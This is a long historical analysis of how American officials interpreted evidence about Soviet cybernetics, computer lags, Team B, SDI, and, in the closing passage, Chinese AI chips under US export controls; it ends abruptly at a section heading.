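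The historian Slava Gerovitch describes the American alarm over Soviet cybernetics in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009). In the early 1950s the Soviet press attacked cybernetics as a pseudo-science. Scientists rehabilitated it after Stalin's death, and in October 1961 they published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism* in time for a Communist Party congress. The congress adopted a programme promising to use cybernetics and computers widely in industry, planning and management. Newspapers began to call computers "machines of communism".

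### The warning of 1962

John J. Ford led a CIA task force that studied these publications. On 15 October 1962 he spoke about Soviet cybernetics to Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at the home of the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, until news of the Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him. Two days later he sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger, a special assistant to the president. Ford wrote that the communist countries had a joint programme to win the contest with the West through cybernetics, while the United States had "neither a program, nor a philosophy" for it. He wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had no official position on the subject.

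Schlesinger passed the warning on to Robert Kennedy in a memo of 20 October, during the missile crisis. He wrote that an "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give Moscow "a tremendous advantage", and that if Americans went on neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished". By 1970, he thought, the Soviets might have a radically new way of producing goods, with self-teaching computers managing whole groups of industries.

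In November the president asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to compare what the two countries were doing. Wiesner, who regarded Wiener as his mentor, set up a panel that included the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow had already written in a letter of 1 November that he thought Soviet mathematical planning amounted to no more than the combined similar work of American corporations. The Soviets were collecting a great deal of economic data, but nobody had worked out how to make good use of it.

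Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who worked with the panel, later recalled that it had dismissed the CIA's account as "a fairy story". He joked that the panel had been too honest, since a frightening report would have brought his field all the money it could use. Like the missile engineers on the Hyland panel, these experts reached a conclusion against their own interests. But Simon was praising himself and his colleagues, and they gave up less than he implied. From 1963 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, funded artificial intelligence so generously that Marvin Minsky of MIT remembered being unable to spend all the money.

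### The network that the analysts expected

The CIA kept issuing warnings after the panel broke up. In February 1964 it sent a secret report on Soviet cybernetics to about a hundred people across the government. The table compares the claims in three CIA reports with Gerovitch's findings.

| CIA report | What analysts reported | What there was |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Architects and engineers were planning the Moscow centre of a national economic information system, on a site already chosen | The institute developing the system had a few rooms and no computer, and waited until the mid-1970s for its own building |
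| 1965 | Regional computer centres would have links to one another by 1967 | Centres rarely had more than one machine and belonged to no network |
| 1966 | Some 350 computer centres might become nodes of a national network | In 1968 the whole of Lithuania had nine computers |

In 1967, the institute in the first row received its first computer, a slow machine that it had to install in a local high school. Its first "network" consisted of that machine and a better one in Leningrad.

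The analysts were less confident about the network than the table suggests. The CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) said the Soviets were still at an early stage of building it. It also sensibly blamed the weakness of Soviet computing on poor production technology in the factories rather than a lack of scientific knowledge.

Their evidence for a "marked acceleration" of the programme was weaker. They counted new journals, conferences and institutes, and reported that six new institutes had roughly doubled the total in 1965. But by their own account, the institutes at Yerevan and Baku were reorganised computer centres, and the one in Leningrad studied sociology. Such a count could mislead, Gerovitch explains, because scientists used new names such as "biological cybernetics" to revive genetics and several other subjects that had been dangerous to pursue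 under Stalin. The number of Soviet cyberneticians could therefore rise quickly without anyone changing what they worked on.

The CIA was more careful in a 1964 report, *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR*, which relied mainly on work that Soviet scientists had published by 1 May of that year. The analysts judged that Soviet research on pattern recognition, machine learning and search methods compared favourably with American research. They found that Soviet work on machines that could plan was at a very early stage, but that the West had made little progress on it either. They said nobody could yet evaluate what artificial intelligence might achieve, but thought it would strongly help a centralised system like the Soviet one if it greatly improved economic or strategic planning. Published papers are poor evidence of whether a government will put computers in its factories, although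 they are good evidence about the state of theoretical research, since papers are what it produces.

Ford and his colleagues made that second inference, and Gerovitch thinks they confused the enthusiasm of Soviet scientists with government policy. The scientists were campaigning for money and reform from officials who doubted the whole idea, so they had reason to describe cybernetics as the key to communism. They would have written much the same things if the government had been fully committed, so their articles had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and were weak evidence of its policy. The party programme was better evidence because it came from the leadership, but the leadership could easily promise that computers would be useful without being committed to developing them.

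### What happened to Glushkov's plan

The analysts were right that somebody was designing a national network. Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, recalled in *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, dictated in January 1982, that Alexei Kosygin had personally asked him for the design. Glushkov drew it up between 1962 and 1964, the year Kosygin became prime minister, and sent it to the government, which took no decision. Simon's "fairy story" was therefore too harsh a description of Soviet ambitions, even if it was fair about Soviet achievements.

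One obstacle was the armed forces, which had computers and did not want to share them. Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* describes Colonel Anatoly Kitov's proposal for a network of military computer centres that would work on economic problems in peacetime, which the military disliked. When economists made a similar request in the mid-1960s, the defence ministry replied that it received all the money it asked for while the economists received nothing, and that "if we cooperate, neither of us will get any money".

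Glushkov tried again on 1 October 1970, when he went to the Kremlin to ask the Politburo to pay for what he now called the All-State Automated System. According to CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*, the system would have kept state planning but used computer models to make it faster, and he also considered electronic money. The Politburo did not fund the system as he had proposed it, and each industrial ministry built its own instead. In Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015), Gerovitch explains that ministries did not want to share information or power, so they made systems that could not work with one another. The new machines also produced more paperwork, and the number of documents circulating in the economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s.

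The American analysts had assumed that a centralised state would find it easy to build a centralised network. That assumption was reasonable but wrong, because the officials who would have had to run the network expected it to leave them worse off. The scientists' publications would not have revealed this opposition, since people seeking funding seldom mention how many of their superiors are against them.

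The mistake seems to have come mostly from reading the campaigners and not their opponents, rather than from self-interest. Ford had a stake in the alarm, since he led the group that studied Soviet cybernetics and wanted the United States to start its own national programme. The CIA's analysts also kept to their view after Wiesner's experts had rejected it, but people often hold on to a belief too long without having a stake in it. Schlesinger, who had no obvious stake, accepted Ford's account within days. Five years after Sputnik, officials also had good reason to take Soviet technical claims seriously.

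The alarm persisted into 1967, when the colonel in charge of the U.S. Air Force's Foreign Technology Division warned of a "cybernated, world-powerful command and control center in Moscow". That same year, Soviet leaders concluded that they were losing ground.

### Copying IBM

In 1967, experts told the Soviet leadership that its efforts to speed up the production of modern computers had failed, according to Bodrova and Kalinov's *How IBM Won*, a study based on declassified Soviet documents. The gap with the leading countries was still growing. The government chose to borrow American designs rather than adopt other proposals from leading Soviet scientists. Cappiello reports that the historian Anne Fitzpatrick calls this the "Make-or-Take" decision, because the Soviets could either keep struggling to mass-produce advanced technology themselves or get it from the West.

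The result was the Ryad series, a family of general-purpose computers that the Soviet Union announced in 1967 and developed with its East European allies from 1969. Its designers followed IBM's System/360, which had gone into production in 1964–65, and later the System/370. All the machines in such a family can in principle run the same programs, so a customer can buy a larger one without rewriting software. According to CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), the Soviets probably chose the IBM design because a great deal of software and design information was available for it and because they knew it worked.

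Soviet engineers did not have IBM's components, so they had to work out their own way to build machines that behaved like IBM's, with mixed success. An East German model, the ES-1040, ran an unmodified IBM operating system without trouble, but Hungarian users tried and failed to run an IBM program on the Soviet ES-1020.

The CIA thought the Soviet bloc had been about seven years behind the West in general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s, and predicted that the lag would grow. It expected that by the late 1980s Soviet users would have machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. Copying IBM had saved the bloc's designers time and risk, but it tied them to IBM's design, and they could not start imitating a new model until IBM had unveiled it.

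### Measuring the lag in years

Copying also made the Soviet lag easier to measure. A Soviet computer designed to do the work of a particular IBM model can be compared with it directly, which is much harder when two countries build machines for different purposes.

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) measured the Soviet lag for each kind of product as the number of years between an American manufacturer's first delivery and a Soviet manufacturer's first delivery of a product that did the same job. For example, American firms had delivered the first commercial supercomputer in 1976, and CIA analysts did not expect a Soviet one before 1985, so the lag was at least nine years.

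Using information available in November 1984, they found that the United States led in every field of general-purpose digital computing. The lead was smallest, at least three years, in internal memory, which holds the data a computer is working on. It was largest, more than ten years, in high-performance magnetic storage, which keeps large amounts of data on disks. In microprocessors, which put a computer's main calculating circuits on one or a few chips, the lead was four to six years.

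The CIA analysts matched nine American microprocessor designs with Soviet counterparts and gave a lag for each. The lags ranged from three years, for the Intel 3002, to seven years, for designs from Motorola and Intel. The median was five years, in the middle of the range the analysts reported for microprocessors.

First delivery dates don't measure quantity, so a country that delivered one machine in 1980 would get the same score as a country that delivered 10,000. Western firms shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the analysts suspected that the Soviets made between a thousandth and a hundredth as many, or roughly 60,000 to 600,000. They thought the American lead would be at least several years longer if they could include volume and quality.

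The method could also have made the Soviets look weaker than they were. The analysts studied civilian products and assumed them to be a fair guide to military ones. If the armed forces had better computers that never appeared in a catalogue, the military lag would have been shorter than they estimated. Despite the lag, the analysts believed the Soviets had enough computers for the most important military projects, especially those that needed only a few, and that civilian users and the East European allies bore most of the shortage.

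On one point, these analysts assumed that evidence they lacked would eventually turn up, much as the missile gap estimators had. They had no evidence that any particular Soviet weapon contained a Soviet microprocessor, but called it "simply a matter of time" before they found some. They had better grounds than the missile estimators, since they knew that the chips existed and had reliable reports of military interest in them.

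Later evidence supports the main finding. The documents that Bodrova and Kalinov studied show that in 1967 Soviet leaders believed they were behind and falling further back. The CIA could not have influenced that judgement, and Soviet officials had little reason to invent a failure of their own. Because the documents concern the 1960s, they support the direction of the 1984 estimate more than its size. The CIA's figures for different years are also roughly consistent. In 1966, it noted that the input and output equipment on the best new Soviet computer, the BESM-6, matched American equipment that had been available for six years, and it later gave a lag of about seven years for the mid-1970s.

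The analysts did worse when they had nothing to measure. In the same 1985 report, they gave the Soviets about an even chance of a major breakthrough in a field such as optical storage or optical computing, which uses light instead of electric current. They thought a breakthrough could offset some Soviet weaknesses in missile defence and reconnaissance. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without achieving one. One failure doesn't refute a forecast of even odds, but it is hard to see what evidence could have supported odds that high for a country that was five years behind in ordinary chips.

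Measurement helped mainly because there were real machines to study. Soviet manufacturers described them in catalogues and showed them at trade fairs, and in 1978 an American firm obtained a Soviet microprocessor and examined it. Customers will find out if a catalogue is false, so it is closer to an index than a speech about the machines of communism is. The method also left analysts less room to adjust their conclusions. If a Soviet factory had delivered a supercomputer in 1980, the lag would have been four years regardless of what anyone in Washington wanted.

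Counting alone would not have been enough. The analysts of 1966 had counted institutes and journals, whose numbers the Soviets could increase by renaming existing ones. Renaming a 1975 computer could not give it the capabilities of a 1985 one.

It is hard to find a self-serving motive behind the 1985 estimate. The CIA's summary attributed the Soviet lag to conditions in the Soviet Union, including central planning, secrecy, production quotas and officials' fear that computers would loosen their control of information. It did not list American export controls, as it might have if the agency had wanted to show that they were working. The estimate also gave no support to anyone who wanted a large American programme to catch up with Soviet computing.

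### The $13 million computer

Soviet efforts to buy American computers were a different kind of evidence about the lag. In 1977, the Carter administration refused to let Control Data, a Minnesota computer company, sell the Soviet Union a Cyber 76 for about $13 million. The Soviet weather service wanted it for forecasting. But the Cyber 76 was essentially a renamed CDC 7600, which American nuclear weapons laboratories used, and officials feared that the Soviets would use it for military work.

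Both sides of the dispute over computer sales could cite Soviet eagerness to buy. Opponents, led in the Senate by Henry Jackson, could say that Moscow wanted the computers because it needed them, so the United States should withhold them. Supporters could say that a country which bought American computers would stay dependent on American parts, repairs and software. As secretary of state, Henry Kissinger had made a broader version of this argument to the Senate in 1974, saying that trade might draw the Soviet economy into a degree of interdependence with the rest of the world and make relations more stable. American officials and companies had much the same dispute over selling Nvidia's AI chips to China half a century later.

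The Soviet request was good evidence that the country lagged in computers, since Moscow would hardly have offered scarce foreign currency for the machine if its own factories could supply an equivalent. But the two sides agreed about the lag. They disagreed about what would happen after a sale, and Soviet eagerness was almost no evidence on that question, because a government would be just as eager to buy a computer that would speed up its weapons programme as one that would leave it dependent.

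Both sides also had a stake in the answer. Control Data stood to gain the sale and a foothold in a large market. Its head, William Norris, had signed a ten-year agreement on scientific cooperation with the Soviet government in 1973, and argued that American companies could learn from Soviet research. Kissinger needed something to offer Moscow in return for better relations. Jackson had run for president in 1972 and 1976 as a critic of those relations, and the Defense Department gained influence over trade whenever the government treated a sale as a military question. These interests explain why the groups drew different conclusions from the same fact, but they don't show which conclusion was right.

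In February 1976, a Pentagon task force led by J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments had offered a way of separating the two. It recommended that the government worry less about finished products and more about the knowledge of how to design and manufacture them. A buyer who learns how to make computers can go on making them. The advice suited Texas Instruments, which made its money by selling products and whose advantage over its competitors lay in manufacturing knowledge. It was also largely right, judging by the CIA's later finding that technical information from IBM, some openly available and some confidential, had helped the designers of the Ryad series more than the IBM machines they managed to obtain and study.

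Even manufacturing knowledge did not always help. In the 1970s, the Soviets bought a complete factory from a Japanese company to make plated-wire memory, which resists radiation and so appeals to weapons designers. The company handed over the plant, in Yerevan, in December 1976, and stopped making the memory itself that year. The CIA reported that the factory could produce 120 million bits of memory a year but made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, under 5 per cent of its capacity for that period. The Japanese equipment worked, but Soviet metals were not good enough. The CIA still thought that buying whole factories or detailed knowledge could close a particular gap for a time.

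This record weakens the claim that selling one Cyber 76 would have helped Soviet industry catch up. The fear that the Soviets would use the machine itself for weapons work had a firmer basis, since supercomputers were among the things they most lacked, and a computer that predicts the weather can also do the calculations for a bomb. Refusing the sale was therefore easier to defend as a way to deny Moscow one powerful machine than as a way to preserve the American lead.

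The argument from dependence was not much stronger. The Soviet bloc did come to depend on American computing, but mostly by copying IBM's machines rather than buying them. Washington could put pressure on a customer who needed spare parts by threatening to stop deliveries, but that threat did not work on engineers who already had the manuals. Carter tried to use Soviet demand to apply pressure in July 1978, when he blocked the sale of a Sperry Univac computer to the news agency TASS in protest at the trials of Soviet dissidents. The courts had convicted the dissidents a few days earlier, so the refusal could punish Moscow but could not affect the verdicts.

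## Team B and the Strategic Defense Initiative, 1976 to 1991

In the mid-1960s, American intelligence agencies underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy, after earlier predicting hundreds that did not exist. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the historian Raymond Garthoff compares their forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers with the number later deployed.

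| Year of forecast | Forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Even the Air Force, in its dissent from the 1964 estimate, expected no more than 900 Soviet launchers by mid-1970. The estimators had assumed that Soviet leaders wanted enough missiles to deter an attack and would see no need to match the American total. Garthoff finds this assumption hard to understand, because the United States also mainly wanted to deter an attack, yet had chosen to build more than 1,000 ICBMs.

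### Who chose the panel

In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers who thought the agencies were underestimating Soviet progress, asked President Ford to let other experts re-examine the evidence. William Colby, the director of the CIA, put them off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. One outside panel studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and another studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft. The third, which is the one people usually mean by Team B, studied what Soviet leaders were trying to achieve.

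Leo Cherne, the board's chairman, wrote in *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board* that the CIA's director would choose the panels in consultation with a committee of the board, whose members included the physicist Edward Teller. Bush approved a draft of the letter with the words "let her fly!!" People who already thought the estimates too optimistic therefore helped choose the panels that would check them.

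Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led Team B. He and his colleagues wrote in their report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), that the organisers had deliberately picked experts "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), this choice of members "predetermined" the outcome. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan disagreed. He argued that the aim was to find out why earlier estimates had been wrong, so it made sense to ask people who had doubted them. A similar exercise in 1962, he said, might have used sceptics of the missile gap.

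Moynihan had a point, since critics are good at finding mistakes. But a panel whose members all hold the same view will probably endorse it whether or not the evidence supports it, so Bush could learn from Team B's arguments but very little from the fact that its conclusion was sombre. The committee thought the two technical panels had been more useful, because their members and the agencies' analysts had changed each other's minds on some points.

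### The missing submarine detector

The United States kept some of its nuclear missiles on submarines because an enemy would struggle to find them in the open ocean. In 1975 the intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets had little chance of learning to detect and track these submarines within ten years. Team B thought this judgment was far too confident.

Team B argued that finding American missile submarines was one of Moscow's highest priorities, and that it would be "totally uncharacteristic of the Soviets" if it were not. Soviet engineers had worked on the problem since the late 1950s. They knew they were behind in detecting submarines by sound, so in the mid-1960s they turned to other methods, such as looking for magnetic disturbances or traces of a submarine's wake. Their spending on research had grown a great deal since then. Given this effort, the team wrote, "the absence of a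 deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one that the Americans had failed to notice.

A simple example shows what is right and wrong with that last step. Suppose an analyst starts with a probability of 0.4 that the Soviets have a detector that American intelligence would notice, 0.1 that they have one it would miss, and 0.5 that they have none. The analyst learns that nobody has noticed a detector, which rules out the first possibility. The probability of a hidden detector rises from 0.1 to 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17, so Team B was right to take the idea somewhat more seriously. But the probability that the Soviets have a working detector of any kind falls from 0.5 to about 0.17, so the analyst should be much less worried about American submarines than before.

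The most likely explanation was that the research hadn't worked. Team B's own account made this plausible, since it described Soviet engineers trying unusual methods that American engineers had barely explored. Yet in discussing submarines, Team B named no evidence, or lack of evidence, that would have counted against a Soviet success. The missile gap estimators had at least applied their rule about missing evidence to missiles they knew the Soviets could build.

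In the end, the team claimed only that nobody could forecast Soviet progress without a thorough review by neutral scientists, and that the chance of success was "not zero". This was a reasonable case for paying for the review, because a Soviet breakthrough would have done so much damage. According to Garthoff, the threat never arose.

### Team B's record

The table compares Team B's main claims with later evidence, mostly from Garthoff.

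| Team B's claim in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Soviet factories would probably build a large number of Backfire bombers, perhaps 500 by early 1984 | They built 235 |
| The Backfire could have an intercontinental role as well as a regional one | The Soviets deployed it for regional missions, and its range was much shorter than Team B thought |
| The SS-16, a mobile ICBM, would "continue apace", and the Soviets could convert shorter-range SS-20s into ICBMs | They deployed no SS-16s and converted no SS-20s |
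| It was hard to overestimate the Soviet effort on beam weapons against missiles | Their big laser programme ended in 1978 because it could not do what was needed to intercept a warhead |
| The civilian economy was not holding back Soviet strategic forces | Soviet leaders had just slowed their military spending, and did not speed it up again for nine years |
| Estimates since the early 1960s had repeatedly understated Soviet strategic aims | Forecasts of ICBM numbers from 1963 to 1968 were much too low |

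Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong. That is too harsh, since his own figures support the last of them. He also agrees with Team B that the agencies neglected Soviet bombers and missiles aimed at Europe and Asia because Americans cared most about weapons that could reach America. Although Garthoff had worked on the CIA's estimates himself in the late 1950s, he is right that most of Team B's predictions were wrong. Team B was better at explaining why the old forecasts had been too low than at making new ones.

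Team B's influence is also disputed. According to the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), Team B changed how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat. Garthoff thinks it made some of the agency's statements about Soviet aims more cautious but otherwise had little direct effect. The Senate committee rejected a newspaper's claim that Team B had reversed the 1976 estimate.

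### Accusations of bias

Each side in this dispute thought the other's judgement was self-serving. Team B wrote that the estimators sometimes played down the Soviet build-up because it was awkward for détente (the policy of better relations with Moscow) and for the talks on limiting nuclear arms. But the low forecasts began in 1963, six years before those talks, and Team B itself thought the talks first strongly influenced the estimates in 1968. The Air Force's forecast was also too low, even though a high one would have served its interests. A wish to protect détente therefore can't have caused the original mistake, though it may have helped to prolong it.

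Critics also saw a political motive in Team B. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise "camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimates bleaker. Some members of the advisory board were also helping to organise what became the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that campaigned against détente. Team B's conclusion suited their campaign, but it also matched the beliefs for which Team B's members had been chosen, so it was almost impossible to tell whether interest or belief had produced it.

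Team B's view of Soviet caution looks like a reversible reading. Team B held that Soviet leaders behave cautiously when the balance of power is against them and boldly when it favours them, so neither kind of behaviour in a given year could show that their aims were peaceful. But the theory did predict that Soviet behaviour would become more aggressive as Soviet forces grew, and Team B thought the danger might peak between about 1980 and 1983. The invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 fitted this prediction, but by 1986 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was pressing for large cuts in nuclear weapons.

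The team's judgement of the Backfire shows signs of a double standard. The team admitted that the Soviets had few tanker aircraft, had practised little refuelling and flew the bomber on fairly short missions, which suggested a regional role. But it gave more weight to the bomber's equipment for refuelling in flight and to a tanker that the Soviets might build later. It also distrusted Soviet arms negotiators who said the bomber was for regional use, while relying on what Soviet leaders told audiences at home. Trusting the domestic statements more was sensible, because the negotiators had an obvious reason to mislead Americans. The small amount of refuelling practice was harder to dismiss, because crews need practice before they can fly missions that depend on refuelling.

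### Reagan's shield and the Soviet protest

On 23 March 1983, President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" (quoted by the Nuclear Museum). His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, paid for research into ways of destroying Soviet missiles in flight, including lasers and space-based weapons. SDI attracted some of Team B's supporters. In his *Remarks to the Institute for Foreign Policy Analysis* on the program's fifth anniversary, Reagan (1988) greeted Edward Teller and Malcolm Wallop, a senator who had defended Team B.

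Soviet leaders protested at once that the United States was trying to take away their ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in Soviet missiles, then withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI.

American officials used Soviet opposition to SDI to argue that the programme was worth having. Four years after announcing it, Reagan called it "a singularly effective instrument for bringing the Soviets to the bargaining table" in *Statement on the Strategic Defense Initiative*. A White House planning file released by the Reagan Library (2025) includes the line that the Soviets "would love it" if the United States dropped SDI, and proposes a speech to young SDI scientists, partly to counter threats to the programme's budget in Congress. In the anniversary speech (Reagan Library, 1988), Reagan spoke of "years of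 concerted Soviet efforts to kill our SDI program".

Reagan's argument was about SDI's value as leverage, and Soviet protests were better evidence of that than of whether a laser could hit a missile. In making it, he did not claim that the protests proved the shield would work. When congressmen said it wouldn't, he replied only that it had no chance unless Americans developed and tested it.

A Soviet government that expected SDI to fail would still have had several reasons to complain. One was that even a poor shield could be dangerous after an American first strike. The Soviet Union had about 6,000 warheads on its long-range weapons in 1980. If it launched them all, a shield that could stop 500 would let 5,500 through. If an American attack had left it with 600, the same shield would let only 100 through. American analysts had reasoned the same way about Soviet missile defences, which they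 thought Moscow would value mainly for stopping a weakened American retaliation.

Soviet leaders also feared weapons that could attack the ground from space. In August 1983 they proposed a treaty against the use of force in space and "from space against the Earth", continuing a campaign they had begun before Reagan's speech. They worried about the cost of an arms race in space, particularly as their own defence industry wanted to build similar systems. They also saw a chance to embarrass Washington internationally. They believed that neither side could safely cut its missiles while the other was free to build missile defences, so they had to raise SDI in any serious negotiation. With so many other reasons to protest, they were about as likely to do so whether or not SDI would work, so their protests were almost no evidence that it would.

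### What Soviet records show

In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Pavel Podvig reconstructed the Soviet response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee. He also used memoirs, interviews and earlier histories, including a book on Soviet arms control by Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolai Detinov.

At first, the Soviet government did very little beyond protesting. In the third quarter of 1983, the commission that ran Soviet military industry held about 20 meetings, and none dealt with anything that Podvig could link to SDI. The commission set up a group under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to study beam weapons. The group concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototypes before about 2000, but the government went on protesting. Soviet scientists had good reason to be sceptical, because they had already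 tried and failed to turn lasers into missile defences.

Soviet concern was greatest in the summer of 1985. On 15 July the Soviet leadership approved two large research programmes, one for defences on the ground and one for weapons in space. They were meant to create the technical basis for a shield by 1995, in case the Soviet Union needed one. The programmes are an unreliable measure of alarm, because many of the projects already existed and Soviet designers had found that describing their work as an answer to SDI helped them to get money. Most of the new projects never went beyond paper.

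After Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for cheaper ways to defeat an American shield, and in the summer of 1987 the Soviet government approved two programmes of countermeasures. Engineers studied missiles whose engines would burn out sooner, missiles that would spin so that a laser could not heat one spot for long, better decoys, and weapons to destroy the shield's satellites. The Soviets estimated that the programme with several of the anti-satellite weapons would cost less than 1 per cent as much as the 1985 space programme. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because designers had put nearly every Soviet space project, including the Mir space station, into the 1985 programme.

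The history of Skif, a spacecraft designed to attack satellites with a laser, shows how far Soviet priorities had moved. In 1985 the leadership ordered engineers to speed up the project and fly a mock-up as early as 1986. In February 1987 officials cancelled the onboard tests that resembled weapons experiments, because they would have embarrassed Soviet negotiators. The mock-up took off on 15 May but failed to reach orbit because of a software error. By September all work on its successor had stopped.

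At the Washington summit in December 1987, Gorbachev effectively dropped his demand for limits on SDI and signed a treaty with Reagan eliminating both countries' intermediate-range missiles. Podvig concludes that Soviet leaders had by then accepted they could counter an American missile defense system fairly easily.

### Whether the alarm produced concessions

Some participants believe that SDI did much more than this. Gerold Yonas, its first chief scientist, has always felt that it played some role in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. A stronger version of this view is that SDI forced Moscow to make concessions by confronting it with a technological contest that the Soviet economy could not sustain. Supporters can point out that the Soviets walked out of arms talks in late 1983 and agreed a year later to return, insisting that the new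 talks cover weapons in space. They can also point to the large cuts Gorbachev offered at Reykjavik.

Podvig replies that the Soviets came back with almost the same positions they had held in 1983. If limiting SDI had been their main goal, they should have offered more on missiles in return. He found no sign that they ever considered such a trade, and thinks they were willing to wait until Washington changed its mind. On his account, SDI delayed arms control, because Soviet leaders wanted cuts anyway and saw it as an obstacle. Contrary to the hope expressed in a Pentagon study, they did not lose interest in missiles, and began work on new ones that could get past a shield.

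The timing supports Podvig. Gorbachev withdrew the Reykjavik offer when SDI worried him most and signed a treaty when it worried him less. Reagan didn't trade SDI for anything either. Before the Washington summit he said "We will not bargain it away", the Los Angeles Times reported in *‘Stop Charade’ About Missile Shield, Reagan Tells Kremlin*. Still, Kataev's papers are better evidence of what Soviet officials built and proposed than of what Gorbachev privately feared. SDI may have made him keener to negotiate, even if it did not change the terms he accepted.

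### Convenient readings in Washington and Moscow

The Reagan administration had an obvious interest in reading the Soviet protests as a sign that even the Soviets took SDI seriously, because that reading helped it argue for funding. Congress had cut SDI's budget, and Reagan said the cuts had delayed the programme by one to two years.

Reagan also used Soviet statements about their own missile defences to argue for SDI. Moscow long denied that it was doing similar research, and in November 1987 he told it to "stop the charade". Gorbachev then said on American television that the Soviet Union was doing "all that the United States is doing", which Reagan called a watershed. Reagan had used the denial to justify SDI by saying that the Soviets were hiding a programme, and he now used the admission to justify it too. He was largely right about the programme. Kataev's papers describe a broad Soviet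 effort, although much of it was less advanced than Reagan implied.

Reagan also rejected the Soviet denials while accepting the Soviet alarm as sincere. He had good reason to believe Gorbachev's admission, because it weakened the Soviet case against SDI. He should have been more suspicious of the protests, which served Soviet interests whether or not anyone in Moscow was afraid. By the anniversary speech in March 1988, Gorbachev had stopped insisting on limits. If Soviet opposition was evidence that SDI was valuable, its decline should have made Reagan a little less sure of that value, but he was still citing the earlier opposition.

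The Soviet defence industry had the most to gain from a large American threat, and it pressed for a matching programme even though Soviet experts doubted that the American technology would work. The political leaders' view changed with their interests. In 1985 they treated the Skif laser as part of preserving the nuclear balance, but in 1987, when they wanted a treaty, they treated it as a nuisance and worried less about SDI. They also had new evidence by then, because their engineers had finished studying the countermeasures. Velikhov's group had reached its sceptical conclusion years before, when hardly anyone in power had a use for it, so the calmer view was not simply invented to suit the treaty.

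## The Huawei phone of 2023 and the DeepSeek model of 2025

Reagan used Soviet protests as evidence about an American policy, and officials in Washington have since used Chinese products in much the same way. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of AI chips to China. Over the next 27 months two Chinese companies surprised many Americans, Huawei with a phone and DeepSeek with an AI model. Both supporters and opponents of the restrictions cited these products as evidence for what they already thought.

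### What the controls restrict

An AI chip does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Developers run thousands of these chips together for weeks to train a model, and then need more to run it for customers. The chips must exchange data constantly, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip.

The American company Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Chipmakers name their manufacturing processes in nanometres (nm), and a lower number means smaller and more efficient circuits. The most advanced processes use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has none, because the Dutch government blocked the sale under American pressure. SMIC uses older machines, which need several passes to print the finest patterns.

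The first Trump administration targeted particular companies. It put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and in 2020 barred foreign factories from using American technology to make chips for it. According to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, Huawei hoped early in 2023 to sell 30 million phones that year, down from 240 million in 2019.

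On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration extended the controls to the whole of China. It banned sales of AI chips that exceeded set limits on both processing power and link speed, and it restricted sales of equipment for making advanced chips. It wanted to push Chinese chip manufacturing back to processes older than 14 nm.

Officials had misjudged how Nvidia would respond. They expected Chinese customers to fall back on a chip from 2017, because designing a new one for China would normally take years. But Nvidia could slow the links on its finished A100 chips by blowing electrical fuses inside them, as CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* explains. It sold the result as the A800, and with a little more work it turned the newer H100 into the H800. Officials knew by December 2022 that the rule was not working as intended, but took until October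 2023 to ban both chips.

The government has revised the controls several times since. The table draws on RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) and, for the latest change, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

| Date | What the government changed | Problem it wanted to fix |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Banned the A800, the H800 and similar chips | Nvidia had adapted its chips to the first rule |
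| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to run models quickly | China could combine imported memory with its own processors |
| January 2025 | Made chip factories check their customers more strictly | TSMC had made AI chips that ended up with Huawei |
| November 2026 | Required licences for chips in foreign data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies | Chinese companies could rent chips that they could not import |

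### A phone launched during a visit

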